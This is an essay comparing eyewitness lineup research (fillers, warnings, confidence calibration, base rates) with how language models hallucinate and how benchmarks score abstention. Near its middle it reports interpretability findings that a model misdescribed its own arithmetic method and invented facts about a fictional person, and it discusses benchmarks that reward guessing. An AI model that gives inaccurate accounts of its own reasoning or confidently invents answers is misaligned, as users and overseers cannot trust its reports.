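This is probably because people judge their choice by comparing it with each of the alternatives. Imagine a lineup in which two men resemble the culprit and four do not. A witness who picks one of the two sees that he matches her memory much better than four of the other five, and these easy comparisons make her feel sure. But they don't help her with the only difficult question, which is whether the culprit is the man she picked, the other man who resembles him, or neither.

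Duds therefore make a witness's guess sound more convincing, besides giving an innocent suspect little protection. A police report could still truthfully describe the lineup as one suspect and five fillers. *The dud-alternative effect in memory for associations* (Hanczakowski, Zawadzka and Higham, 2014) also describes this inflated confidence in multiple-choice memory tests that include an implausible option.

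### A theft in virtual reality

Most mock crimes are short videos on a flat screen, with little to distract the viewer. Moore, Zwemer and colleagues (2025) used virtual reality to make the experience more realistic in *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*. Their 1,055 participants were 842 children aged 5 to 13 and 213 adults aged 18 to 35. Each wore a headset and watched two men steal a woman's bags in a park. Participants could look in any direction, and the thieves were visible for either 6 or 34 seconds. Each participant then viewed two lineups, one for each thief, but only one of the lineups included the thief. They rated their confidence on a four-point scale.

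Participants remembered the thieves badly. They identified the thief in only 12 to 24% of the lineups that contained him, depending on their age and how long the thieves were visible, compared with about 46% in a typical laboratory experiment. Children who reported the highest level of confidence picked a thief 22 times and an innocent face from a lineup without the thief 102 times. Each lineup had six faces, so an estimated 17 of those 102 picks would have fallen on an innocent suspect. Suspect-identification accuracy was therefore 22 out of 39, or 56%, when guessing would have given about 50%.

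Even this low figure may be too high. Dividing by six is accurate only if each innocent face is equally likely to attract a mistaken choice, but in one target-absent lineup the youngest children picked the same man in 52 of their 155 choices. If he had been the suspect, the number of mistaken identifications would have been about twice the estimate. Moore and colleagues cite work by Fitzgerald and others showing that this method overstates accuracy at high confidence. Many of the experiments behind the high average for pristine lineups also used it.

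Adults gave the highest confidence rating in only 15 of 426 decisions. Eight of these were identifications, and all eight were of fillers. Eight identifications are too few to estimate how accurate confident adults are, and in a real case the police would know that a filler was innocent. The adults' caution fits the theory that witnesses with weak memories demand a closer match before they claim certainty. The children were much less cautious, especially the youngest, who gave the highest rating in almost a third of their decisions.

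The study therefore gives more reason to doubt confident children than confident adults. Wixted and Wells reviewed only experiments with adults and had already listed children as a possible exception. The study also does not show the effect of a brief view, because participants who saw the thieves for 34 seconds did not do significantly better than those who saw them for 6 seconds.

Moore and colleagues also list earlier experiments in which confident witnesses were less than 95% accurate, including some with a delay of only ten minutes and others with a culprit 12.5 meters away. They count any result below 95% as a failure, which is a demanding standard. Children aged 4 to 6 failed it in a 2021 experiment even though 87% of their confident identifications were correct. Such results weaken the claim that confident witnesses are nearly always right, but confidence could still be useful evidence.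 Mickes and Wixted accept that the link between confidence and accuracy must break down when memory is weak enough. They have not said how weak, and a court cannot measure the strength of a witness's memory.

### The reply, and where experts now stand

Berkowitz and colleagues summed up the position they were attacking as "confidence trumps all". In a short response, *Doing right by the eyewitness evidence*, Wixted, Mickes and colleagues (2021) say they never held this position and that their critics quoted them out of context. They think the phrase describes the mistake of the jurors who convicted innocent people.

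This is a fair account of their published work, which sets conditions on when to trust a confident witness and treats confidence expressed in court as misleading. The testimony in New York was less careful, at least as Berkowitz and colleagues quote it, and a juror could easily have concluded that initial confidence outweighs everything else. The reply also doesn't answer the practical objection. The two sides agree about pristine lineups but disagree about how much to trust a confident witness when nobody knows how pristine her lineup was.

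Expert opinion has moved toward Wixted's view. Seale-Carlisle, Quigley-McBride and colleagues (2024), in *New insights on expert opinion about eyewitness memory research*, surveyed 76 scientists and compared their answers with those in earlier surveys. According to the University of Aberdeen's *UK courts 'getting it wrong' on eyewitness evidence*, about 90% of experts in 2001 thought that confidence had little to do with accuracy, and about the same share now accept that the two are linked under proper conditions. Garrett, one of the critics, also co-wrote the survey.

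Some other critics have also moved closer to Wixted's view. Wade and Lindsay, who published their reasons for doubt in 2018, joined him and Mickes in writing *Eyewitness suspect identification* (Lindsay, Wixted and colleagues, 2025), which describes what they call an emerging consensus. They argue that the link between confidence and accuracy varies in predictable ways, depending partly on how the police came to suspect the person, which was one of the critics' main concerns. They do not regard all of their claims as firmly established.

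Experts who agree about proper lineups may still disagree about how many real lineups are proper. British police, for example, do not routinely ask witnesses how confident they are, so their lineups usually lack one of the five pristine conditions. Travis Seale-Carlisle, who led the survey, wants them to start asking.

### Familiar names and missing answers

A language model can make an error much like that of a witness who mistakes a lookalike for the culprit. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a familiar name can switch off the default refusal to answer even when the model has no other information about the person. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when researchers triggered this artificially, the model fairly consistently claimed that Michael Batkin, an invented person, played chess.

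In both cases a feeling or signal of familiarity takes the place of the specific knowledge the question requires. The comparison is limited because the researchers showed only that the mechanism can cause invented answers, not how many of a model's errors it explains, and because their method captures only part of the model's computation.

The same researchers found that the model's descriptions of its own work could be wrong. To add 36 and 59, it used one process to estimate the sum and another to work out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1. On a harder problem, finding the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. These findings are a good reason not to accept a model's explanation as proof that it knows something. They don't prove that its confidence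 is equally unreliable, since it got the sum right while misdescribing the method.

Replacing the right option in a multiple-choice question with "none of the other answers" creates the equivalent of a target-absent lineup. Bedi and colleagues did this with medical questions in 2025. The wrong options in a good exam are plausible, so one of them often closely resembles the right answer, much as an innocent suspect may resemble the culprit. A model that simply picks the best match will choose that wrong option. To answer correctly, a model has to reject even the best match, as a witness must when the culprit is absent.

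Choosing "none of the other answers" is like rejecting the lineup, not like saying "I don't know", because it claims that every other option is wrong. If a model scores much lower when this option replaces the right answer, it may have been matching patterns on the original questions instead of working out the answers. But it may also have learned to avoid this option, which is rarely right in ordinary exams. Examiners can check this by adding the option to some questions without removing the right answer.

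Multiple-choice questions can also produce something like the dud effect. If a model divides its probability among four options and three are absurd, nearly all of it will go to the fourth, even if the fourth is false. A probability of 95% may then mean only that the other options were worse.

### Checking from outside

If confidence can mislead without any visible sign, the natural remedy is to check an answer against something other than stated confidence. For a witness, that means looking for evidence that doesn't depend on her memory, ideally before the lineup. Berkowitz and colleagues also cite research by Grabman and others in which confidence predicted accuracy better when combined with the speed of the identification and a test of how well the witness recognizes faces.

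Many of a model's answers are easier to check. A user can look up a birthday in a reliable source, and a program can run the model's code or redo its arithmetic. Developers can also borrow the idea behind fillers by mixing questions about invented people into a test, where any biography the model supplies must be false. The test shows how often a model makes things up, but not which of its answers about real people are wrong.

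Outside evidence is hardest to get when people need it most. A robbery by a stranger may leave no evidence except the victim's testimony, and people often ask a model about things they can't easily verify. In such cases, stated confidence may be the best guide they have, even though it sometimes misleads.

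## The view that the test and its scoring should change, not the witness

Wixted and his critics disagree about how courts should interpret a witness's confidence. Gary Wells, who later wrote the 2017 review with Wixted, argued in 1978 that psychologists could do more good by studying how the police obtain a witness's answer. Someone who knows that stress harms memory can only estimate, after the fact, how much it harmed a particular witness's memory. But the police can change what they tell witnesses at future lineups, and so prevent errors that a court would otherwise have to detect.

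Courts are bad at detecting mistaken identifications. *Eyewitness Identification Procedures* (Wells, Small and colleagues, 1998), the white paper behind the pristine conditions, estimated that at least 77,000 people a year became defendants in the United States after an eyewitness identified them. All the country's eyewitness experts together could handle perhaps 500 cases. Cross-examination works against liars, but mistaken witnesses are usually sincere. In a 1979 experiment, mock jurors watched cross-examinations of people who had seen a staged crime, and believed about four in five of these witnesses, whether or not the witness had picked the right person. The white paper therefore set out to improve the evidence rather than ask jurors to be more skeptical.

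### Lineups as experiments

The white paper compares a lineup to an experiment on the police's hypothesis that the suspect is the culprit. Many things that spoil an experiment can also spoil a lineup. An officer may press the witness to choose, let slip which person is the suspect, or record a pick of the suspect but not a rejection. The comparison is limited because a psychologist can recruit more volunteers, while the police may have only one witness.

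An experiment tests a hypothesis only if some result would count against it. The photo lineup that Jennifer Thompson saw contained only suspects, so it could hardly produce such a result. Whichever face a witness picked would look like a success to the police. Wixted and Wells therefore compared this kind of lineup to a multiple-choice test with no wrong answer, on which a student who knows nothing gets full marks.

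Including fillers in a lineup helps reveal guessing but doesn't prevent it. In an experiment that Wells published in 1993, 200 people watched a staged crime and then viewed a photo lineup, after a warning that the culprit might not be in it. When the lineup included the culprit, 54% picked him and 21% picked nobody. For other witnesses, Wells removed the culprit's photo without replacing it. If the 54% had relied on recognition alone, about 75% of these witnesses (the 54% plus the 21%) should have picked nobody, but only 32% did. One filler's share of the choices rose from 13% to 38%.

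Wells and colleagues conclude that witnesses tend to pick whichever lineup member looks most like the culprit, and there is always someone who does. A low criterion for making an identification could produce a similar result, because the second-best face may also exceed it. Under either explanation, many witnesses who picked the culprit would have picked an innocent person if the culprit had been absent.

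### The warning that the culprit may be absent

Roy Malpass and Patricia Devine tested a simple remedy in 1981. Florida Tech's *Eyewitness Errors* describes how a man they had hired walked into a lecture, argued with the instructor and committed an act of vandalism. Over the next three evenings, 100 of the witnesses viewed live lineups. Some received instructions that implied the vandal was in the lineup, and their answer form had no option for choosing nobody. The others were told he might be absent, and their form included that option.

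When the vandal was absent, 78% of the unwarned witnesses picked an innocent man, compared with 33% of the warned ones. When he was present, 87% of the warned witnesses still identified him, and the rest rejected the lineup. The unwarned witnesses who failed to identify him all picked an innocent man.

The experiment had only about 25 people for each combination of instructions and lineup, and it changed the spoken instructions and the form together. But later work found a similar effect. Across six experiments with target-absent lineups, Brian Cutler and Steven Penrod found that 78% of witnesses picked someone after biased instructions and 39% did after unbiased ones. A 1997 meta-analysis by Nancy Steblay found that the warning reduced identifications when the culprit was absent and had no effect when he was present, which would make it an improvement with no downside.

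Quinlivan's experiment showed that earlier hints that the culprit will be in the lineup can weaken the warning's effect. An officer who phones a victim to say "we've got someone" may therefore undermine the instructions, even if a colleague later reads them out word for word, so reformers have to count that phone call as part of the test.

### What caution costs

The psychologist Steven Clark, in *Blackstone and the Balance of Eyewitness Identification Evidence*, denies that the warning is free. The title refers to the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Clark thinks most lineup reforms involve an exchange of this kind. He averaged the results of many experiments, including 19 on instructions, and found that correct and false identifications nearly always rose or fell together:

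| Reform | Guilty suspects identified | Innocent suspects identified |
|---|---|---|
| Warn witnesses that the culprit may be absent | 59.6% → 53.2% | 15.1% → 8.9% |
| Use fillers who look more like the suspect | 74.0% → 64.2% | 44.3% → 22.1% |
| Stop officers from nudging witnesses | 78% → 36% | 36% → 14% |
| Match fillers to the witness's description instead of the suspect's face | 43% → 57% | 8% → 16% |

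The figures on nudging come from a single experiment by Clark's own team. They trained the people running the lineups to encourage hesitant witnesses with remarks such as "take your time", without pointing to any face. The encouragement more than doubled identifications of both guilty and innocent suspects.

Signal detection theory predicts this pattern if a reform mainly changes the witness's criterion, as the warning does. In Clark's figures, 82% of identified suspects were guilty without the warning and 86% with it. Poor viewing conditions and long delays made more difference, lowering that share from 84% to 75%. So these circumstances affect the value of an identification more than most of the reforms do, although Wells had wanted psychologists to leave them aside because nobody can control them.

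This is a serious objection to the claim that reform has no downside, but a weak objection to the warning itself. With 1,000 guilty and 1,000 innocent suspects, the warning would lose 64 correct identifications and prevent 62 false ones, a trade that anyone who accepts Blackstone's ratio should welcome. The trade looks even better if most suspects are innocent. If only 35% were guilty, as Wixted and Mickes estimated for Houston, 1,000 lineups with the warning would lose about 22 correct identifications and prevent about 40 false ones.

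Some of the lost identifications were also worth little as evidence. If an officer's encouragement leads a witness to pick a guilty man, her choice partly reflects the officer's suspicion rather than her memory. A jury that hears about both the suspicion and the identification will count the same evidence twice. This reply is strong for identifications that depended on nudging or poor fillers, but weaker for those lost to the warning, which may also deter a witness who recognizes the culprit but doubts herself.

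The estimated benefit of sequential lineups, in which the witness judges one photo at a time, depends heavily on which studies are included. The white paper described the evidence for these lineups as impressive, but in Clark's 43 comparisons they raised the share of identified suspects who were guilty only from 78% to 80%. A review by Steblay and others found a larger benefit but left out four studies that Clark had included, all unfavorable to sequential lineups.

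### Reforms that improve both numbers

Changing the test can sometimes do more than make witnesses cautious. Clark allows one exception to his rule, which is that a lineup produces fewer false identifications than a showup and slightly more correct ones. However, the police can often arrange a showup within minutes, whereas a lineup takes longer. In one experiment, the harm from the delay outweighed the benefit of using a lineup. In an immediate showup, 70% of witnesses identified the guilty man and 18% an innocent one, compared with 32% and 14% in a lineup a day later.

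*On the possible advantages of combining small lineups with instructions* (Therre, Bell and colleagues, 2024) reports another possible exception. Volunteers watched a film of four soccer hooligans attacking a rival fan and then tried to find each of the four in a lineup. Some saw six faces per lineup and heard the usual warning. Others saw only three faces and were told that the culprit was unlikely to be there and that they should pick someone only if very certain. The second group identified more culprits, and the two groups did not differ in how often they picked innocent suspects.

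The gain came from combining the two changes. Witnesses recognized the culprit more often among three faces than among six, but those who guessed were twice as likely to pick the suspect. The stricter instructions made up for that by reducing guessing. Two online experiments are not enough to overturn the rule that lineups need at least five fillers. And if police have strong evidence against a suspect, telling a witness that the culprit is probably absent would mislead her.

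Unsure participants in this experiment had to click a button saying that the person was not present, which is a rejection, not an abstention. An explicit "don't know" option would avoid this, though it may itself affect judgment. Clark's averages don't separate the two either, because his category of non-identifications can include both "he is not there" and "I don't know".

### Why accuracy scores make guessing pay

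Kalai and his coauthors make a similar case for language models, arguing that the tests are partly at fault. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and usually report accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. Kalai and his coauthors point out that a model therefore never does best by abstaining, since some answer always has a chance of being right.

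If two models have the same knowledge, but one abstains when it is unsure and the other guesses, the guesser will have the higher accuracy. A developer who selects models by accuracy will therefore select the guesser. Unlike an all-suspect lineup, a benchmark has wrong answers that can be counted, but accuracy penalizes them no more than blanks.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten benchmarks from well-known leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for abstaining, including SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10. Its guidelines give a 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and a 5 or 6 to a fair answer with some factual errors, so a model may still score higher by inventing an answer than by abstaining.

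Better models or web search would not remove the problem. Some questions have no answer that anyone could find, such as the birthday of a person who never made it public, and scoring those questions by accuracy will always favor guessing over abstaining.

### Deriving the threshold for an answer

The remedy is an old one in human exams, including India's engineering entrance test and earlier versions of the American SAT: deduct points for errors. Kalai and colleagues want each question to state a confidence target, written *t*. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score from answering is

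*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering is worthwhile when the expected score is greater than zero. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) turns that condition into *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*. The *pt* terms cancel, which leaves *p* > *t*. So with this penalty, answering is worthwhile exactly when the chance of being right exceeds the target.

In the earlier example of 100 questions, the model got 45 of 50 right at high confidence and 15 of 50 at low confidence. Its total score depends on the target:

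| Target *t* | Penalty for an error | Answer everything | Abstain at low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 45 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 50 | 43.75 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −60 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −300 | 0 |

At a target of 0.75, the 40 errors from answering everything subtract 120 points from the 60 gained by right answers, for a score of −60. The cautious policy makes only 5 errors, which lower its score from 45 to 30. At 0.2, the 15 right answers among the low-confidence questions add more points than the 35 errors subtract, so answering everything scores 50 and the cautious policy scores 43.75. The two policies tie at a target of 0.3, because 30% of the low-confidence answers are right. At 0.9, even the high-confidence answers have a net score of zero, since exactly 90% of them are right.

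The formula also lets us compare Blackstone's ratio with a benchmark's penalty. If one false accusation is as bad as ten missed culprits, the penalty is 10, and a witness should accuse someone only when she is more than 10/11 (about 91%) sure. This is only a rough guide, since an identification is not yet a conviction.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Most earlier attempts to penalize errors did so without telling the model. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the successor to the 2025 paper, calls a question that states its scoring rule an "open rubric". Without a stated rule, the model has to guess how cautious to be, and a model that suits one penalty will do badly under another. Stating the rule lets a single model do well under all of them by adjusting its criterion for answering.

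They tested this on the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA with four leading models of the time. They also added a simple safeguard, in which the model answered twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. The arrows show how the safeguard changed the average score per question:

| Model | Accuracy, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
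| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the scoring penalized errors, the safeguard raised every model's score, even if the models had not been told about the penalty. Telling the models about the penalty also raised all four models' scores without the safeguard, most of all Grok 4's, because they abstained more.

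Kalai and colleagues also report that the safeguard helped when the stated penalty was zero. This result is less impressive because, in that condition, they replaced the safeguard with a procedure that picked the better of the two answers and never abstained. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. The models were told the penalty but were still too confident to abstain often enough.

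A second experiment helps separate caution from knowledge. With no rule stated, GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of the questions and got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. The older o4-mini hardly ever abstained and got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2% right. So the two models knew about the same amount, and the large difference in errors came from when they chose to answer.

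GPT-5-mini also abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. Abstaining lost it about 6 right answers per 100 questions and avoided about 56 errors, so only around 9% of the answers it withheld would have been right, compared with 43% of those it gave. Clark's trade-off still applies, because caution lost some right answers, but the size of that loss depends on discriminability. The model avoided nearly ten errors for each right answer it lost, while the lineup warning prevents about one false identification for each correct one it loses, if half the suspects are guilty.

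The warning to witnesses corrects a false belief that the right answer must be among the options, while the confidence target specifies the penalty for an error. The instruction in Therre's experiment to choose only if "very certain" is closer to a confidence target, though it doesn't include a number.

### Replies and adoption

Kalai and colleagues concede that people who use a chatbot rarely state a confidence threshold. A model could learn to be careful when a question mentions penalties and go on guessing when it doesn't. For this reason, *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which evaluates systems that look up documents before they answer, doesn't tell the systems its scoring rule. It deducts 4 points for an error, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 80%. The evaluation therefore measures how a product behaves as sold, but not whether it could be more careful if asked, so developers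 also need tests that state the penalty.

Scoring responses only as right answers, errors or abstentions also leaves out hedged answers and treats all errors as equally bad. Inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than inventing an elevator's weight limit. Kalai and his coauthors accept these limitations too, but defend their three categories as an improvement on scoring answers only as right or wrong.

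*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) supports the call for reform but notes that accuracy scores encourage guessing more strongly on multiple-choice questions than on open ones. On average, 100 blind guesses earn 25 points on questions with four options, but only about a quarter of a point on questions that ask for birthdays. The reward for guessing is therefore smallest for the kind of invented fact that Kalai's theorem describes best, although a model with partial knowledge has more to gain.

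No one in this debate has shown that changing the benchmarks would change the models. The SimpleQA experiment shows which scores would favor a safeguard, but not how developers would respond. GPT-5-mini abstained much more often than o4-mini while most benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining. Benchmarks are also only one influence on models. *I-CALM* (2026), a study of prompts that encourage abstention, cites evidence that training on people's ratings can make a model's language more overconfident. Developers can also put the penalty directly into the rewards they use in training, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) develops this approach.

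By late 2026 some evaluators had begun to penalize errors. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that adds a point for a right answer and deducts one for an error, equivalent to a confidence target of 50%. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* uses a stricter penalty. But in September 2026 *The Missing "I Don't Know"* found that four widely used benchmarks, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, still gave no credit for abstaining. All four date from 2019 to 2021, so they are a poor guide to newer tests. Even so, this is the pattern Kalai and his coauthors warned about in 2025, in which additional measures penalize errors while familiar benchmarks keep their old scoring.

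## Which measure shows whether confidence tracks accuracy

Psychologists disagree about whether to trust a witness's first statement of confidence, partly because they have summarized results from much the same kind of experiment in different ways. In 2014 the American Psychological Association told a court that confidence and accuracy were only weakly correlated. Three years later, Wixted and Wells called the relationship strong, based partly on experiments that had supported the earlier conclusion.

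### From correlations to calibration curves

The earliest studies used a correlation coefficient, written *r*, which is 0 when two quantities have no linear relationship and 1 when they rise together perfectly. Researchers scored each witness 1 for a correct decision and 0 for an error, then correlated these scores with confidence. In the late 1970s they mostly found values between .00 and .20. These studies pooled all the witnesses, whether the witness picked the suspect, a filler or nobody.

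In 1995 Siegfried Sporer and three colleagues reviewed 30 experiments and analyzed separately the witnesses who picked someone ("choosers"). For choosers, *r* averaged .41, which falls between the conventional values for a medium effect (.30) and a large one (.50). Confidence is a poorer guide to whether a rejection is correct, so pooling choosers with witnesses who picked no one had hidden much of the relationship. Wixted and Wells list several later papers that nevertheless cite Sporer's review as evidence that the link between confidence and accuracy is weak.

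Peter Juslin, Nils Olsson and Anders Winman raised a more basic objection in 1996. They showed that *r* can be low even when witnesses are perfectly calibrated. Here are two invented groups of 100 witnesses, with the number who are right in parentheses:

| Stated confidence | Share who are right | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10 (1) | 40 (4) |
| 50% | 50% | 80 (40) | 20 (10) |
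| 90% | 90% | 10 (9) | 40 (36) |
| Correlation *r* | | .36 | .72 |

A juror should believe a witness who says "90%" equally whichever group she is in. But *r* is twice as high in group B, because more of its witnesses give ratings near the ends of the scale. Laboratory witnesses often resemble group A because they have all watched the same film for the same length of time, so their memories are similarly strong.

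Juslin and his colleagues recommended plotting a calibration curve, which shows the share of choices that are right at each level of confidence. This suits a court better than a correlation does, because the court knows how confident the witness was and wants to know how likely she is to be right. In a 2006 experiment by Neil Brewer and Gary Wells, witnesses tried to identify a thief and a waiter from a film. The correlation between confidence and accuracy (*r*) was only .32 for the thief and .36 for the waiter, yet the share of choices that were right rose from 27% at 0 to 20% confidence to 85% at 90 to 100% confidence.

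So a low correlation does not discredit a confident witness, but it can mean that confidence reveals little about the other witnesses' accuracy. Eighty of the witnesses in group A say "50%", and their confidence does not help separate those who are right from those who are wrong. The thesis *Realism of confidence in witness identification of faces and voices* found that correlation and calibration were only weakly related across many studies, so neither measure can substitute for the other.

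### Counting only the suspects

A calibration curve counts picks of fillers as errors, although nobody goes to trial because of one. Mickes, in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis and Confidence-Accuracy Characteristic Analysis* (2015), therefore proposed a plot that leaves them out. For each level of confidence, the two measures are:

calibration = correct picks ÷ (correct picks + all mistaken picks)

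suspect-identification accuracy = picks of guilty suspects ÷ (picks of guilty suspects + picks of innocent suspects)

Wixted and Wells used a simple conversion between them, because many older papers had published only calibration curves. Suppose 85% of highly confident choices are right. The odds of being right are then 0.85 ÷ 0.15, or 5.67 correct picks for every mistaken one. In a fair lineup of six that doesn't contain the culprit, only one mistaken pick in six falls on the innocent suspect. For every 5.67 guilty suspects, witnesses therefore pick one-sixth of an innocent suspect:

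5.67 ÷ (5.67 + 1/6) = 0.97

The same witnesses, with the same memories, are right 85% of the time by one measure and 97% by the other. The conversion raises low figures even more. If 27% of hesitant choices are right, suspect-identification accuracy is 69%. Choosing at random would give 14% on the first measure and 50% on the second, if half the lineups contain the culprit. (Like most of the published curves, this calculation ignores picks of fillers from lineups that do contain him.)

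Wixted and Wells also asked Sporer's team for the original data from their 30 experiments, but only three sets survived. In these, *r* averaged .37, so confidence accounted for just 14% of the variation in accuracy. But when Wixted and Wells counted only identifications of suspects, accuracy rose from 61% at the lowest level of confidence to 97% at the highest.

Each new measure has made witnesses look better. The changes are well justified, since a juror never has to judge a witness who picked a filler. The evidence also extends beyond a few old experiments. A Bristol doctoral thesis, *Eyewitness Identifications and Assessments of Them* (2025), reanalyzed more than 58,000 identifications and found that those made quickly and with high confidence were consistently more than 90% accurate. Still, the higher figure is partly due to the lineup, because most of the witnesses' errors are filler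 picks, which that figure leaves out.

One of Mickes's own experiments shows how much the fillers contribute. She showed 500 students four faces, ostensibly to have them count the faces. After ten minutes of playing Tetris, some of the students saw a lineup of six faces, and others saw a single face, as in a showup. The table gives accuracy at 90 to 100% confidence, calculated from her published counts and adjusted to equal numbers of guilty and innocent suspects:

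| Test | All choices | Choices of a suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Lineup of six | 79% | 97% |
| Single face | 82% | 82% |

Confident witnesses were about equally likely to be right with either test according to the first column, but much more reliable with a lineup according to the second. Most of the lineup's advantage at this level of confidence came from witnesses mistakenly choosing fillers. Mickes adds that people may underestimate how hard it is to judge a single face, because they have no others to compare it with.

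Neither Mickes nor Wixted and Wells discuss language models, but their arithmetic suggests that the accuracy of more than 95% that researchers report for confident witnesses is the wrong benchmark for models. A chatbot asked for a birthday gives one date, and nothing in the answer shows whether that date is wrong. The user is in the same position as the police after a showup. If 85% of the model's confident answers are right, the other 15% reach the user as errors, and the 85% can't be converted to 97%. Calibration over all answers is therefore the closer guide for models.

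Users have something like fillers when they can detect some of a model's errors, such as when a program crashes or a cited book turns out not to exist. The 1/6 in the formula is the share of errors that go undetected. If a check catches half of a model's errors and rejects no right answers, that share becomes 1/2, and the remaining answers are 5.67 ÷ (5.67 + 1/2) = 92% accurate.

### Base rates and harder questions

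All these figures also depend on the base rate, the share of lineups that contain the culprit. Most experiments set it at 50%. In real police work it is unknown and probably varies from place to place (Psychonomic Society, *Psychological science can now tell us how many innocent suspects*).

Bayes's theorem shows how much the base rate, the share of suspects who are guilty, matters. It multiplies the odds that a suspect was guilty before the lineup by how many times more often witnesses pick a guilty suspect than an innocent one. Wixted and Wells applied it to fair lineups from a 2015 experiment by Stacy Wetmore and colleagues, in which a highly confident pick multiplied the odds of guilt by about 16.6 and a low-confidence pick by about 3.9. If 35% of suspects are guilty, the starting odds are 0.35 ÷ 0.65, or 0.54. A highly confident pick raises them to about 9, a 90% chance of guilt.

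| Share of suspects who are guilty | Guilty after a high-confidence pick | Guilty after a low-confidence pick |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 80% |
| 35% | 90% | 68% |
| 20% | 81% | 50% |
| 10% | 65% | 30% |

For low confidence at a base rate of 35%, Wixted and Wells give 63% in their main text. Their appendix gives almost exactly that figure for a base rate of 30%, and its numbers imply 68% for a base rate of 35%, as in the table. With either figure, confidence matters more when the police often suspect the wrong person.

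The base rate can change again between the lineup and the trial, so an accuracy rate measured at the lineup may not hold in court. Wixted and Wells imagine 10,000 highly confident identifications, of which 98% are correct. All 200 innocent suspects insist on a trial, while 97% of the 9,800 guilty ones plead guilty. That leaves 294 guilty defendants and 200 innocent ones, so a confident identification is correct in only about 60% of the cases that juries hear. With less extreme assumptions, the figure is 96%.

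For a language model, the natural counterpart to the base rate is the share of questions it would answer correctly, though this comparison is again an inference from the witness research. The earlier model got 60 of 100 questions right. It was highly confident on 75% of its right answers and 12.5% of its wrong ones, so 90% of its confident answers were right. Suppose that on harder questions it gets only 20 of 100 right, but its confidence separates right from wrong answers as well as before. It will then be highly confident on 15 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so only 60% of the answers it labels "90%" will be right.

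Something similar to the plea effect may also occur with chatbots. If people look up easy facts themselves and ask a chatbot only about the rest, the questions it gets will be harder than those in a general test.

The comparison fails if the model's confidence falls when questions are hard. A lineup's base rate depends on the police and doesn't affect the witness's memory, but a hard question may lower the answerer's confidence as well as their accuracy. People sometimes adjust their confidence well. In a field experiment by Matthew Palmer and colleagues, passers-by saw a stranger for either 5 or 90 seconds. Mickes reanalyzed the data and found that people who had the shorter view were worse at telling the right face from the wrong ones, but their highly confident identifications were about as accurate as those of people who had the longer view.

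*Calibration of Confidence among Eyewitnesses and Earwitnesses* (Olsson and Juslin, 2002) reports that overconfidence varied with the difficulty of the task, and that people who tried to identify voices were overconfident. The models that Anthropic trained in 2022 to predict their own success also became less well calibrated on new kinds of questions. Developers therefore need to test calibration on questions like the ones users will ask.

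### Measures for language models

Mickes argues that the right measure depends on who is using it. A police chief choosing between two lineup procedures should prefer the one that better separates guilty from innocent suspects, because it will yield more identifications at any given level of reliability. A juror has only one identification to judge and needs to know how accurate witnesses are at that level of confidence. Similarly, a developer choosing between models needs to know how well each model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, while a user with a single answer needs to know how often answers given with, say, 90% confidence are right.

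**Expected calibration error** shows whether users can trust the percentages a model states. The evaluator groups answers by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A score of 0 is the best possible, but a model can get it when errors on different subjects cancel out. For example, a model that gives 80% confidence on equal numbers of history and chemistry questions scores 0 if it gets 60% of the history questions and 100% of the chemistry questions right.

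The Brier score measures how far each statement of confidence was from the outcome. The evaluator counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, subtracts the stated confidence, squares the difference, and averages the results. Lower is better. If an answer's true chance of being right is *p* and the model states *c*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

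The first term on the right penalizes miscalibration and is zero when the model states the true chance that its answer is correct. The second is largest when that chance is 50%, so the score also favors a model that can separate answers that are almost certainly right from those that are almost certainly wrong. But the score doesn't measure how much the model knows, and a model that got every question wrong and always stated 0% would score perfectly. This matters when developers use the Brier score as a training reward.

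Farquhar and colleagues judged semantic entropy by the area under the ROC curve, a measure of discriminability. It shows how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation 1, while a score below 0.5 would mean that the model tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than its right ones. People can show this pattern too, as Roediger, Wixted and DeSoto note in *The Curious Complexity between Confidence and Accuracy in Reports from Memory*. Mickes's ROC curves for lineups instead measure how well witnesses tell guilty suspects from innocent ones.

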